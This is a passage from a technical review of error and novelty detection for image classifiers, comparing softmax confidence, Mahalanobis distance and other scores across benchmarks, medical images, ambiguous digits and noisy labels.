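| Point | Distance to nearer centre | Confidence | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 6 | 0.9997 | 0.03% |
| (0.1, 0) | 1.9 | 0.60 | 40% |

A monitor that uses distance would reject the first point and accept the second. The first is very unusual, but only in its vertical coordinate, which is irrelevant to the class here. The second is quite ordinary, since about one in six points lies farther than 1.9 from the centre of its cluster, but it is almost exactly between the classes.

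Distance does help detect errors among familiar points in this example, though less well than confidence. Errors occur near the boundary, which is away from both centres, so their distances are larger than those of most right answers. Across both clusters, the AUROC for errors is about 0.8 for distance and 0.96 for confidence. The benchmark shows the same pattern on the familiar CIFAR-100 images, with 0.83 for Mahalanobis and 0.90 for softmax.

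The confidence of 0.9997 assumes that the point belongs to one of the two classes. This is doubtful, because fewer than one in 60 million points from either cluster would lie as far as 6 units from its centre. Something has probably changed, and whether the classifier is right depends on what changed. If new lighting has moved every point upward, the answer is still almost certainly right. If the point comes from a third class centred at (2, 6), the answer is wrong, but the softmax confidence is still 0.9997. This is why a distance score can do better than softmax confidence on new classes and worse on unseen sub-classes.

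### A rounding error that weakens softmax

Rounding may explain some of the poor results for softmax in earlier work. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual setting, the top class's probability rounds to exactly one when its logit is more than about 17 above the others. All images with a larger gap get the same score, so the monitor can't rank them. In 64-bit arithmetic, this happens only when the gap exceeds about 37.

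Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when they stored logits with 16 bits to save disk space and the softmax results dropped. They then found that 32 bits were not enough either. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the test images, and the AUROC for detecting errors was 85.9 (out of 100) at 32-bit precision and 94.9 at 64-bit precision. The Mahalanobis distance scored 90.4 on the same test, so it would have wrongly appeared to beat softmax at 32-bit precision. The convolutional networks were less confident, and rounding hardly affected them.

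An engineer can easily fix the rounding problem by computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers, or by first dividing the logits by a constant so that fewer probabilities round to one. Published comparisons that used 32-bit softmax scores from a transformer may still understate the baseline's performance.

### Training for novelty detection

The results so far concern scores computed from a network after training. Some methods also change the training to make the network better at detecting novel inputs, which can make its confidence a less reliable predictor of its errors.

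FD-Shifts includes a method that DeVries and Taylor proposed in 2018 for OOD detection. It adds a confidence output to the classifier and, during training, mixes the true label into the prediction when that output is low. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, this confidence separated house numbers from correctly labelled images better than the plain softmax score did (AUROC 0.978 against 0.958). On familiar CIFAR-10 images, both detected errors equally well, at 0.937. On corrupted images, the trained confidence was worse, at 0.840 against 0.865. It was also worse at detecting errors on familiar images in all five other datasets, by 3 to 7 points. On the tissue images, the special training also lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 89.7%. The gain on new classes did not hold for networks trained on CIFAR-100, where the trained confidence scored 0.75 on house numbers and plain softmax scored 0.88.

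The two-cluster example suggests why such a conflict could arise. Training for novelty detection lowers a network's confidence away from the clusters, so the point (2, 6) should get a low score. But the errors lie between the clusters, among points that count as familiar, where a novelty objective does not reward lower confidence. At best, the ranking of errors stays the same. If confidence drops on (2, 6) and similar points, which the network classifies correctly, those correct answers move down the ranking and mix with the errors. The conflict that *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* reports between the two aims fits this explanation.

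Late in training, a network's features for each class tend to gather tightly around a single point, a pattern called neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, cite work by Harun and colleagues, who controlled the degree of collapse during training. Stronger collapse helped the network detect OOD inputs but made it generalise less well to them. A plausible reason is that tight clusters make unusual inputs stand out but leave less room for unusual members of a known class.

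OpenMix, a training method that Zhu, Cheng and colleagues published in 2023, instead uses outlier images to help detect misclassified images.

### AUGRC, a measure less sensitive to a few confident errors

The conclusions from FD-Shifts rest largely on AURC, which some of the same researchers later criticized. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. The risk at each step is the number of errors divided by k, the number of predictions the monitor has accepted. An error among the first few is therefore a large share of them, and it continues to raise the risk at every later step.

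Traub and colleagues propose to divide by the total number of predictions instead:

generalized risk(k) = (errors among the k most confident) / n

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the share of all inputs that are undetected failures, averaged over all coverages. For the five predictions with one error, the two measures compare as follows.

| Rank of the error, from most confident | AURC | AUGRC |
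|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each place the error moves up the ranking adds 0.04 to the AUGRC. The AURC increases by 0.05 when the error moves from fifth to fourth and by 0.20 when it moves from second to first.

On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that one method had higher accuracy and a better AUROC for errors than its rival, but a worse AURC because of a handful of very confident errors out of 446. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC may partly favor scores that match labeling mistakes in the test set.

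Across the six familiar test sets of FD-Shifts, the change of measure altered the three best scores, out of 13, on five. That weakens any claim from 2023 about the exact order of scores with similar results. It does not rescue the Mahalanobis distance, because the AUGRC depends only on the accuracy a and the AUROC for errors:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

If two scores come from equally accurate classifiers, the one with the higher AUROC has the lower AUGRC. Softmax has a higher published AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance on all six familiar test sets and under every shift with valid labels. For CIFAR-100, the formula gives AUGRCs (again times 1,000) of about 11 for softmax and 17 for Mahalanobis on familiar images, 49 and 88 on unseen sub-classes, and 170 and 164 on new classes from CIFAR-10. AURC puts the two scores in the same order in all three tests.

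### A wider set of novelty scores in 2025

FD-Shifts tested few novelty scores, and several stronger ones have appeared since. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores under a similar protocol, using both AURC and AUGRC. They trained convolutional networks and fine-tuned transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad categories, and TinyImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet. They used statistical tests to find the group of scores that could not be told apart from the best one.

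Simple scores based on class probabilities performed best for errors on familiar images, on both kinds of network. The softmax baseline was regularly in the top group, along with a generalised form of entropy and, on the convolutional networks, learned confidence outputs. This confirms the 2023 result for errors on familiar images, against a larger and more recent set of competing scores.

The results on new classes narrow this finding. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images in CLIP's feature space. On convolutional networks, energy and maximum logit were strongest for the near group, and scores based on the geometry of the features became strongest as the distance grew. On transformers, the best scores mostly measured how badly a compressed version of the training features could reconstruct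 a new image's features. Softmax was not the leading score in any of these groups. The Mahalanobis distance rarely ranked among the top scores either, even in an improved version with normalised features, although that version was the most frequent winner on ImageNet. Jaeger and colleagues therefore compared softmax with a novelty score that is not the strongest available today.

The study doesn't test corrupted images or unseen sub-classes of known categories, where softmax had its largest lead over the distance score. Like FD-Shifts, it leaves errors on familiar inputs out of the new-class tests. It provides strong evidence on errors on familiar inputs and on new classes separately, but little on unfamiliar inputs that a network may get right.

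Since no score led everywhere, an engineer has to choose one or combine two. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores would work well as OOD detectors for a network from eight measurements of its neural collapse, without using any unfamiliar images. They fitted the predictor to one type of convolutional network and applied it to another. The best score on the predictor's shortlist came closer to the true best than any fixed choice did, reducing the average shortfall by 55% to 80%. But on ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

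### Small changes to the input as a test of confidence

A monitor could also look for fragility instead of novelty by making small changes to an image, such as a slight rotation or some blur, and checking whether the predicted label stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether this check reveals errors that the softmax score misses. Their consistency score combines the share of six mild changes that leave the label unchanged with how much the confidence moves.

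On clean images, consistency was worse than softmax at detecting errors in every family of networks. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset with frozen convolutional features, the average AUROC for errors was 0.876 for softmax and 0.819 for consistency, which also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The maximum logit (0.804) and energy (0.784), two scores proposed for detecting novelty, did worse still. Kalita and Singh attribute the weak energy result to the short training of the final layer, which left the scale of the logits unreliable, so the size of that gap may not carry over to other networks.

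They also give a reason why consistency adds so little. Call the gap between the two highest logits the margin, γ, and let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when the image changes slightly. The label can flip only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ. With a margin of 4, for instance, the logits have to move by at least 2.8. The original output already contains the margin, so a consistency check can add information only if the logits of wrongly labelled images move more than those of correctly labelled ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and found almost no such difference. The size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515.

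One method beat plain softmax on clean data. It averaged the class probabilities over several slightly altered copies of each image, which raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The average is a steadier softmax score, similar to the dropout averages that were among the best scores in FD-Shifts.

Softmax detects errors less well when a change to the input inflates its confidence. Across 19 kinds of corruption combined, softmax and consistency detected errors about equally well (0.835 and 0.828). But under four kinds of noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the consistency score outperformed the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring the image was the most useful check under noise, probably because it removes some of the noise that produced the wrong label. However, when Kalita and Singh trained a combined score on clean images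 only, or on every type of corruption except noise, adding consistency improved it by less than 0.01.

The softmax baseline fails more clearly on adversarial attacks, which FD-Shifts did not include. At the weakest setting that Kalita and Singh tested, softmax separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attacked images got higher confidence. The consistency score reached 0.83 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.72. At the strongest setting, softmax fell to 0.02 and the Mahalanobis distance rose to 0.88. When the attacker also tried to keep the predictions stable, the consistency score no longer detected the attacks, although only 6% to 9% of them still changed the label.

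In the opposite case, softmax did poorly on scans of the retina even though the images were of a familiar type. In the training data, 47% of the scans were normal and 8% showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina, while the test set was split evenly among the four diagnoses. Softmax detected errors there with an AUROC of only 0.78, compared with 0.88 to 0.95 on the other three datasets. The networks had learned that drusen were rare and seldom chose that label, and their wrong answers for those scans were as stable under small changes as any others. Correcting the outputs for the true proportions raised the share of drusen scans that the networks recognised from 14% to 53%. A detector that checks one scan at a time would find little here, because the change was in how often each diagnosis occurred.

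## Harmless and harmful changes to medical images

Some conspicuous changes to medical images have no bearing on the diagnosis, which is the opposite of the problem with the drusen scans. For example, a photograph of a mole may include a ruler, and an ultrasound scan may have annotations. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) used such artefacts to test how well detectors identify unfamiliar images and how well they identify wrong diagnoses.

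### Rulers, annotations and edited copies

Anthony and Kamnitsas sorted two public image collections by hand. D7P contains 1,653 photographs of skin lesions, which a network has to label as moles or as something else, and 250 of them show rulers. BreastMNIST contains 780 ultrasound scans of the breast, labelled normal, benign or malignant, and 228 of them have annotations.

They trained two types of network, ResNet18 and VGG16, on 90% of the images without artefacts. They used the other 10% as familiar test images and the images with artefacts as unfamiliar ones. This is a covariate shift, because a ruler beside a mole changes the image but not its correct label.

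They also made an edited copy of each of the 478 images with artefacts, replacing the pixels of the ruler or annotation with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothing the edges. If a network gives different diagnoses for the original and the copy, the artefact probably changed the diagnosis. The copies are approximate, since nobody knows what the skin under the artefact looked like.

### Two AUROCs for 16 detectors

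Twelve of the 16 detectors in the study are confidence-based, meaning they use the network's output layer. These include the softmax baseline, maximum logit and energy. The other four, including the Mahalanobis distance, are feature-based and use only earlier layers. Anthony and Kamnitsas calculated two AUROCs for each detector, one for finding artefacts and one for finding wrong diagnoses. The table gives averages over five training runs.

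| Images and network | Softmax: artefacts | Softmax: errors | Mahalanobis: artefacts | Mahalanobis: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.769 | 0.621 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.519 | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.578 |
| Ultrasound, ResNet18 | 0.558 | 0.663 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Ultrasound, VGG16 | 0.524 | 0.624 | 0.725 | 0.522 |

Softmax confidence was almost useless for finding artefacts, as was the Mahalanobis distance for finding errors on ultrasound scans. The same division held across most of the 16 detectors. In all four tests, a Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers was best at finding artefacts, and a confidence-based score was best at finding errors. However, the difference on errors was small for skin images with ResNet18, and the familiar test sets had only about 140 skin images and 55 scans. Softmax was also far weaker at finding errors here than on the photographs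 in FD-Shifts, so beating the Mahalanobis distance doesn't make it a good error detector.

Softmax missed the artefacts partly because they sometimes raised the network's confidence. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that a ruler may resemble an intensity pattern that the network has learned to associate with a diagnosis. They also cite a theoretical result that networks that use ReLUs, a common type of unit, can be highly confident far from their training data. They computed the Mahalanobis distance from an early layer, where rulers are easiest to detect, but report that it was comparatively poor at finding errors whichever layer they used.

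They then used each score as a filter, with a threshold set on familiar images. The softmax filter raised the accuracy of the remaining diagnoses but hardly reduced the proportion of images with artefacts. The Mahalanobis filter removed more of those images, but the remaining diagnoses could be less accurate than with no filter. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend combining the two types of filter. In their test, filtering by Mahalanobis distance and then by softmax confidence gave the most trustworthy diagnoses by their criteria, but rejected more images.

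### A large move in feature space that leaves the diagnosis unchanged

As in the two-cluster example, an image can move far in a direction that is irrelevant to its class. Which directions are irrelevant depends on the network's last layer. Suppose a network describes each skin image by two features, h₁ and h₂, and adding a ruler to one image changes its features from (3, 1) to (8, 6). The last layer combines the features into a number, which means "benign" if positive and "malignant" if negative. The correct diagnosis is benign. The table compares two invented models that differ only in the last layer.

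| Last layer | Without ruler | With ruler | Effect on the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: h₁ − h₂ | 2 | 2 | None |
| Model B: h₁ − 2h₂ | 1 | −4 | Changes to malignant |

The ruler moves the image by about 7 units in both models, and any distance computed from these features is the same for both. But the ruler should trigger an alarm only for model B. A score that uses only the image is also the same for both models, so no threshold on either kind of score can be right for both. Even for model A alone, the size of the move doesn't determine whether it is harmful, because a move of only 2 units, to (1.5, 2.5), would flip the diagnosis.

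Softmax confidence does depend on the last layer, but it would also not reveal model B's error. If the output is a logit, the ruler raises the model's confidence from 73% to 98% as the diagnosis becomes wrong.

If a network's last layer multiplies the features by a matrix W, an artefact that adds δ to the features changes no output when Wδ = 0. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues tested this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026) on two chest X-ray networks with 1,024 features each. In both networks, moving the features along any of 1,013 independent directions changed none of the 18 outputs. The researchers moved the features along such directions by three amounts, then compared batches of 200 altered and 200 unaltered cases. A monitor that tracked the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that tracked five of the outputs never did.

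Those moves were artificial, but ordinary changes to the X-rays had a similar, less extreme effect. Badea and colleagues altered brightness, blur, rotation and other properties in 30 ways. Typically, about 87% of the squared movement in the features was in directions that could not affect the five outputs. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%.

How well the alarms tracked harm depended on how harm was measured. Shifts in the average output probability best predicted how much the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) would worsen, while a feature monitor best predicted the loss in AUROC. Both networks fell below the study's minimum standard for diagnostic accuracy on these X-rays, although two better networks reproduced the result for moves that leave the outputs unchanged.

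### Artefacts that a model has learned to rely on

A model may learn to use a nuisance feature if that feature predicts the right answer in the training data. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied this with networks that sort birds into waterbirds and landbirds. They controlled how often the background matched the bird. When shown scenes with no bird, the networks on average labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. In a second test, networks learned hair colour from portraits in which 83% of the grey-haired people were men. These networks labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

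These test images belong to new classes, so any label would have been wrong. But the consistency of the answers shows that the networks relied on the background, and that reliance can also cause errors on real birds. Suppose a landbird contributes −3 to the logit for "waterbird", and a water background contributes +4. The total is +1, so the model wrongly predicts "waterbird". A model that ignores the background gets −3 and correctly predicts "landbird". Both models would be right on a land background. A nuisance feature therefore causes errors when the model relies on it and the feature no longer matches the right answer.

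Novelty detectors are poorly suited to catching these errors because the misleading feature is often familiar. When the background matched the bird in 70% of training images, a Mahalanobis distance threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images let through only 0.8% of unrelated images, such as house numbers and indoor scenes, but 69% of the scenes without birds. The energy score let through 60% of those scenes when background and bird were unrelated in training and 74% when they matched 90% of the time, although the results varied a lot between runs.

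A model would be more likely to learn such a shortcut from the ultrasound collection than from the skin images. In the skin images, 59% of the lesions are moles whether or not the image includes a ruler, so a ruler doesn't help predict the diagnosis. In the ultrasound collection, only 3% of the annotated scans show a normal breast, compared with 23% of the scans without annotations, perhaps because people tend to annotate the lesions they find. The networks in the study could not learn this link because their training images contained no artefacts. But an engineer might try to stop the false alarms by adding the annotated scans to the training set. The annotations would then be familiar, but the network could learn to treat them as a sign of disease. Adding the skin images with rulers would carry much less risk.

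### Reactions to nuisance changes in ordinary photographs

Novelty scores also react strongly to harmless changes in non-medical images. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) collected 31,807 photographs that look much like ImageNet's but show objects outside its 1,000 classes. They used these to separate the effect of a new class from the effect of a change in style or image quality.

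In one example, they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The network still labelled it correctly, and its confidence fell only from about 100% to 98%. Before the zoom, the photograph scored as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images on the energy score and two newer novelty scores, ViM and ReAct. After the zoom, it scored as more familiar than 84% of them on energy and about 61% on ViM and ReAct, but still 95% on softmax confidence.

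Larger tests showed the same sensitivity. Yang and colleagues compared the new-class photographs with sketches of ImageNet's own classes. The Mahalanobis distance rated the sketch as less familiar in about 69% of pairs, and softmax did so in about 54%. A detector meant to find new classes would therefore often flag a sketch of a known object before a photograph of a new one. Some scores separated blurred images from clear ones even when the network was untrained.

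Averaged over 13 convolutional networks, softmax had a higher AUROC for catching errors than any of the eight newer scores in all five tests. It led the second-best score by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points and the Mahalanobis distance by 15 to 26. The maximum logit was slightly better than softmax at telling new classes from ordinary ImageNet photographs (0.805 against 0.798) but worse at catching errors on the same images (0.841 against 0.869). Its advantage on new classes came from ranking misclassified ImageNet photographs as more familiar, which makes those errors harder to catch.

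### Reviewer hours spent on false alarms

Artefacts are common enough for false alarms to take up much of a reviewer's day. In the ultrasound collection, 29% of the scans have annotations. If a clinic processed 200 such scans a day, a perfect detector of annotations would flag about 58. At an assumed five minutes per scan, checking them would take a reviewer nearly five hours. If the network read four in five of the flagged scans correctly, almost four of those hours would go to scans that did not need checking.

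Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, measured false alarms on a model already in clinical use that outlines the liver on CT scans. Three readers judged 400 outlines from routine scans, and a majority rated 13 of them as failures that needed major editing. The study's scores measure the model's uncertainty, not novelty. The best score, which Bennett and colleagues devised, compares the outlines drawn by five versions of the network and measures how much of their surfaces agree to within 2 mm. The table applies the study's flag rates to 200 scans a day, again at five minutes per check.

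| Score | Failures caught | Good scans flagged | Hours a day on false alarms | False alarms per failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface agreement | 13 of 13 | 12% | 1.9 | 4 |
| Softmax confidence | 7 of 13 | 20% | 3.2 | 11 |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 10 of 13 | 37% | 6.0 | 14 |

Even the best score flags three or four good scans for every failure, because failures are so rare. Whether two hours a day is worth it depends on what happens when nobody catches a bad outline. Surface agreement may also miss some failures, since a score that catches only 80% of them would still catch 13 out of 13 about once in 18 tries. On 100 scans from other hospitals, the same threshold flagged 23% of the good ones, which would nearly double the hours spent on false alarms.

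### No consistent winner in medical benchmarks

Studies of medical images have not found one score that is always best. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt and Glocker, 2022) compared nine scores on six datasets and found no advanced method that consistently beat softmax at detecting errors on familiar images. Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues in which no single score dominated under distribution shift. But softmax is not a safe default for every task. In the liver study, its AUROC for detecting failures was 0.64, compared with 0.97 for surface agreement.

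*OpenMIBOOD*, a 2025 benchmark, tested 24 novelty scores on 14 medical datasets and found that conclusions about novelty detection from natural photographs did not carry over to medical images.

Segmentation methods must also turn uncertainty about thousands of pixels into a decision about a scan. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) notes that how a method combines pixel scores strongly affects which failed scans it detects. It adds that such scores do not specify how much of an image a reviewer should see, or what share of the errors would then go unseen. A hospital therefore has to test scores on its own scans. Bennett and colleagues point out that this requires examples of failures, which are slow to collect when a model rarely fails.

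### The case for flagging every odd scan

A clinician might want to see every unusual scan, even if the model's answer is right, because some right answers depend on the artefact. After Anthony and Kamnitsas applied the softmax filter, the images with artefacts that passed had a larger share of diagnoses that were right only because of the artefact. An AUROC for errors counts these answers as successes, but they could be wrong at a clinic that uses different rulers. An unusual scan may also show something important that the model was never trained to report.

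This is a good reason to record unusual scans, but it doesn't mean a doctor should stop and review each one. Badea and colleagues suggest that an alarm about a shift in the features can justify checking how the images were acquired and processed, even if the predictions are stable, while an alarm tied to harm supports human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier model. For instance, if a new scanner setting makes every image look unfamiliar, a technician can investigate it once, so doctors don't have to review 200 scans a day.

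## Ambiguous and mislabelled images as errors on familiar inputs

A network can also misclassify an ordinary-looking scan, either because the image fits two diagnoses or because similar training images had the wrong label. A novelty detector should not flag such a scan, so it can't prevent the error. In *Deterministic Neural Networks with Appropriate Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) studied ambiguous images by generating thousands of unclear digits and adding them to the training data.

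### How Dirty-MNIST is made

Most digits in MNIST are clear, so Mukhoti and colleagues made ambiguous ones with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short code and the other rebuilds the image from the code. They mixed the codes of two different digits and rebuilt an image from the mixture. Mixing a 4 and a 9, for example, can give a shape that could be either.

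Mukhoti and colleagues took the labels from an ensemble, a group of separately trained digit classifiers. Each image received several labels, drawn at random according to the ensemble's class probabilities, so a shape with equal probabilities for 4 and 9 would get each label about half the time. They also used disagreement among the classifiers to filter out images that were junk rather than ambiguous digits.

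This produced 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Dirty-MNIST combines these with equal numbers of ordinary MNIST digits, so half of its training images come from the ambiguous set, and a new image from that set is just as familiar as a clean digit. The unfamiliar images came from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

### Softmax entropy and feature density

Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST and computed two scores for each test image. Softmax entropy measures how widely a network spreads its probability over the classes:

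H(x) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

It is 0 when one digit has all the probability, 0.69 when two digits share it equally and 2.30 when all ten do. The other score is the density of the training data around the image's features h. It uses one Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution per class, with mean μ_c, covariance S_c and weight π_c, the class's share of the training images:

q(h) = Σ_c π_c · N(h; μ_c, S_c)

This resembles the Mahalanobis score, except that each class has its own covariance and the density sums over all classes instead of using only the nearest. The two scores behave as follows in a network suited to the method.

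| Images | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | Low | High |
| Ambiguous digits | High | High |
| Clothing | Anywhere from low to high | Low |

The next table gives the AUROC for telling clothing from the Dirty-MNIST test images.

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

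Entropy does poorly because many ambiguous digits have the same entropy as clothing. Half of the test set is clean and half is ambiguous, so the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two halves. Even if the ResNet's entropy separated clothing from clean digits perfectly, its AUROC for separating clothing from ambiguous digits would be only 0.66.

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) gives a geometric reason. If the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, softmax confidence flags an unfamiliar image only when its features lie closer to a decision boundary than those of about 95% of the training data. Ambiguous digits already lie near the boundaries. On standard datasets, which contain few ambiguous images, Pearce and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99 for softmax, and purpose-built methods typically add only 1 to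 5 points. In one of Mukhoti and colleagues' tests, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, density scored 0.979 and entropy 0.941, a much smaller gap than on Dirty-MNIST.

The density score works only if the network keeps unfamiliar images apart from familiar ones in feature space. LeNet maps some clothing to the same region as digits, a fault called feature collapse. To prevent it, Mukhoti and colleagues want distances between features to stay within fixed multiples of distances between images:

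K₁ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ K₂ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which helps enforce the lower limit. Spectral normalisation restricts how much a layer can stretch its input, which helps enforce the upper one.

The ResNet's density detects unfamiliar images almost perfectly, but it doesn't identify ambiguous digits. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore use both density and entropy. They treat an image with low density as unfamiliar and ignore its entropy. If the density is high, they use the entropy to decide whether the digit is clear or ambiguous. They call the method deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), and the later version of their paper is *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023).

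### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The two scores are meant to measure the same two kinds of uncertainty as the dropout measures in FD-Shifts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguous data, where the same input can have different right answers, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, as when a digit classifier is given a picture of a shirt, and more data can reduce it.

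In an ensemble, the entropy of the averaged prediction is the sum of two terms:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty on familiar inputs, and mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty. The following invented example uses two networks and two images.

| | Network 1: chance of a 4 | Network 2: chance of a 4 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
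|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous digit | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar image | 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

In both cases the averaged prediction is 50% for a 4 and 50% for a 9. Only comparing the networks shows that the second image is unfamiliar, since any one of them alone has an entropy of zero on it. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two images have the same total entropy and one has more mutual information, the softmax entropy of at least some ensemble members must be lower for that image. They conclude that a single network's entropy is an unreliable measure of epistemic uncertainty, even though it can measure ambiguity well.

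### The lowest possible error on an image

Ambiguity also sets a limit on accuracy. Let p(k | x) be the true probability that an input x has the label k. A classifier that answers k is right with probability p(k | x) and wrong with probability 1 − p(k | x). The best it can do is to choose the most probable label, so the lowest possible error at x is

e*(x) = 1 − maxₖ p(k | x)

The frequency of the input, p(x), does not appear in this formula. It only determines how much each e*(x) counts toward the total error over all inputs. If a shape is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, every classifier is wrong about it half the time, whether the training set contained one such shape or a million. A novelty score estimates something like p(x), so it contains no information about this part of the error.

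More data helps a classifier reach the limit. Suppose a shape is a 4 in 70% of cases and a 9 in the rest, and a simple classifier outputs the label that appeared most often with that shape in training.

| Training examples of the shape | Expected error | Excess over the lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 12 points |
| 3 | 39% | 9 points |
| 11 | 33% | 3 points |
| 101 | 30% | Almost 0 |

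The excess comes from too little data and disappears as the shape becomes more familiar, but the remaining 30% never does.

To check whether their scores follow this pattern, Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10. As the training set grew from 10% of the images to all of them, the average log density of the test images rose from −1,715 to −325, which fits falling epistemic uncertainty. Average softmax entropy showed no clear trend, at 0.32, 0.23 and 0.27 for 10%, 20% and 100% of the images. On Dirty-MNIST, average entropy varied between 0.66 and 0.83 over three training sizes, although it would have stayed the same if it measured only the ambiguity of the images.

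### Human disagreement in CIFAR-10H

For real photographs, nobody knows the true label probabilities, but the answers of many people can approximate them. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 511,400 human judgments on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. The paper uses CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 by 32 pixels and some lie close to the border between two categories, so people give different answers.

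Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used these judgments to test whether people disagree about the images that classifiers get wrong. For an image with the official label c, they define

label uncertainty = 1 − (share who chose c) + (share who chose the most popular other label)

Label uncertainty is 0 if everyone chose the official label. If 30 of 51 people see a cat, 21 see a dog and the label is "cat", it is about 0.82. If everyone chose the same other label, it is 2, and the official label is probably wrong. The images that leading classifiers got wrong had a much higher average label uncertainty than randomly chosen images, so errors on familiar images are concentrated where people disagree too. But an average does not measure how many errors were on images that people find easy, and some of the disagreement may come from haste rather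 than ambiguity.

Training on human disagreement can also make a network's confidence more useful. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on the full spread of human answers for each image. Compared with networks trained on a single label per image, these networks were far less confident in their wrong answers and only slightly less confident in their right ones. Accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. However, collecting about 50 judgments per image would be expensive for a large training set.

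### Wrong labels in the training data

Mislabelled training images can cause errors even on clear, familiar images. If annotators label 60% of the cats in a training set as dogs, a classifier that fits those labels well will call every clear picture of a cat a dog. More training images with the same fault would only make this answer more certain. If instead 40% of the labels are wrong but spread evenly over the nine other classes, the right label is still the most common, at 60% against about 4% for each of the others. A classifier that fits these labels well will answer correctly, but with only 60% confidence, even on clear images.

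Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, measured how wrong labels affect novelty detectors. They trained three types of network on 22 sets of labels: four clean, six with real annotation mistakes and 12 with artificial mistakes at matching rates. They trained each combination three times and saved two versions of each network, which gave 396 classifiers. They tested 20 detectors on every classifier with seven unfamiliar datasets, using correct labels for the evaluation.

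The real labelling mistakes on CIFAR-10 came from a dataset in which three people labelled each image. The majority answer was wrong for 9% of images, one person's answer picked at random for 17%, and the worst answer for 40%. Clothing1M used labels scraped from shopping websites, 38% of which were wrong. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, using the best classifier for each detector and set of labels.

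| Training labels | Wrong labels | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0% | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-10, majority answer | 9% | 0.852 | 0.849 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-10, random answer | 17% | 0.851 | 0.899 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10, worst answer | 40% | 0.825 | 0.830 | 0.867 |
| Clothing1M, clean | 0% | 0.776 | 0.852 | 0.871 |
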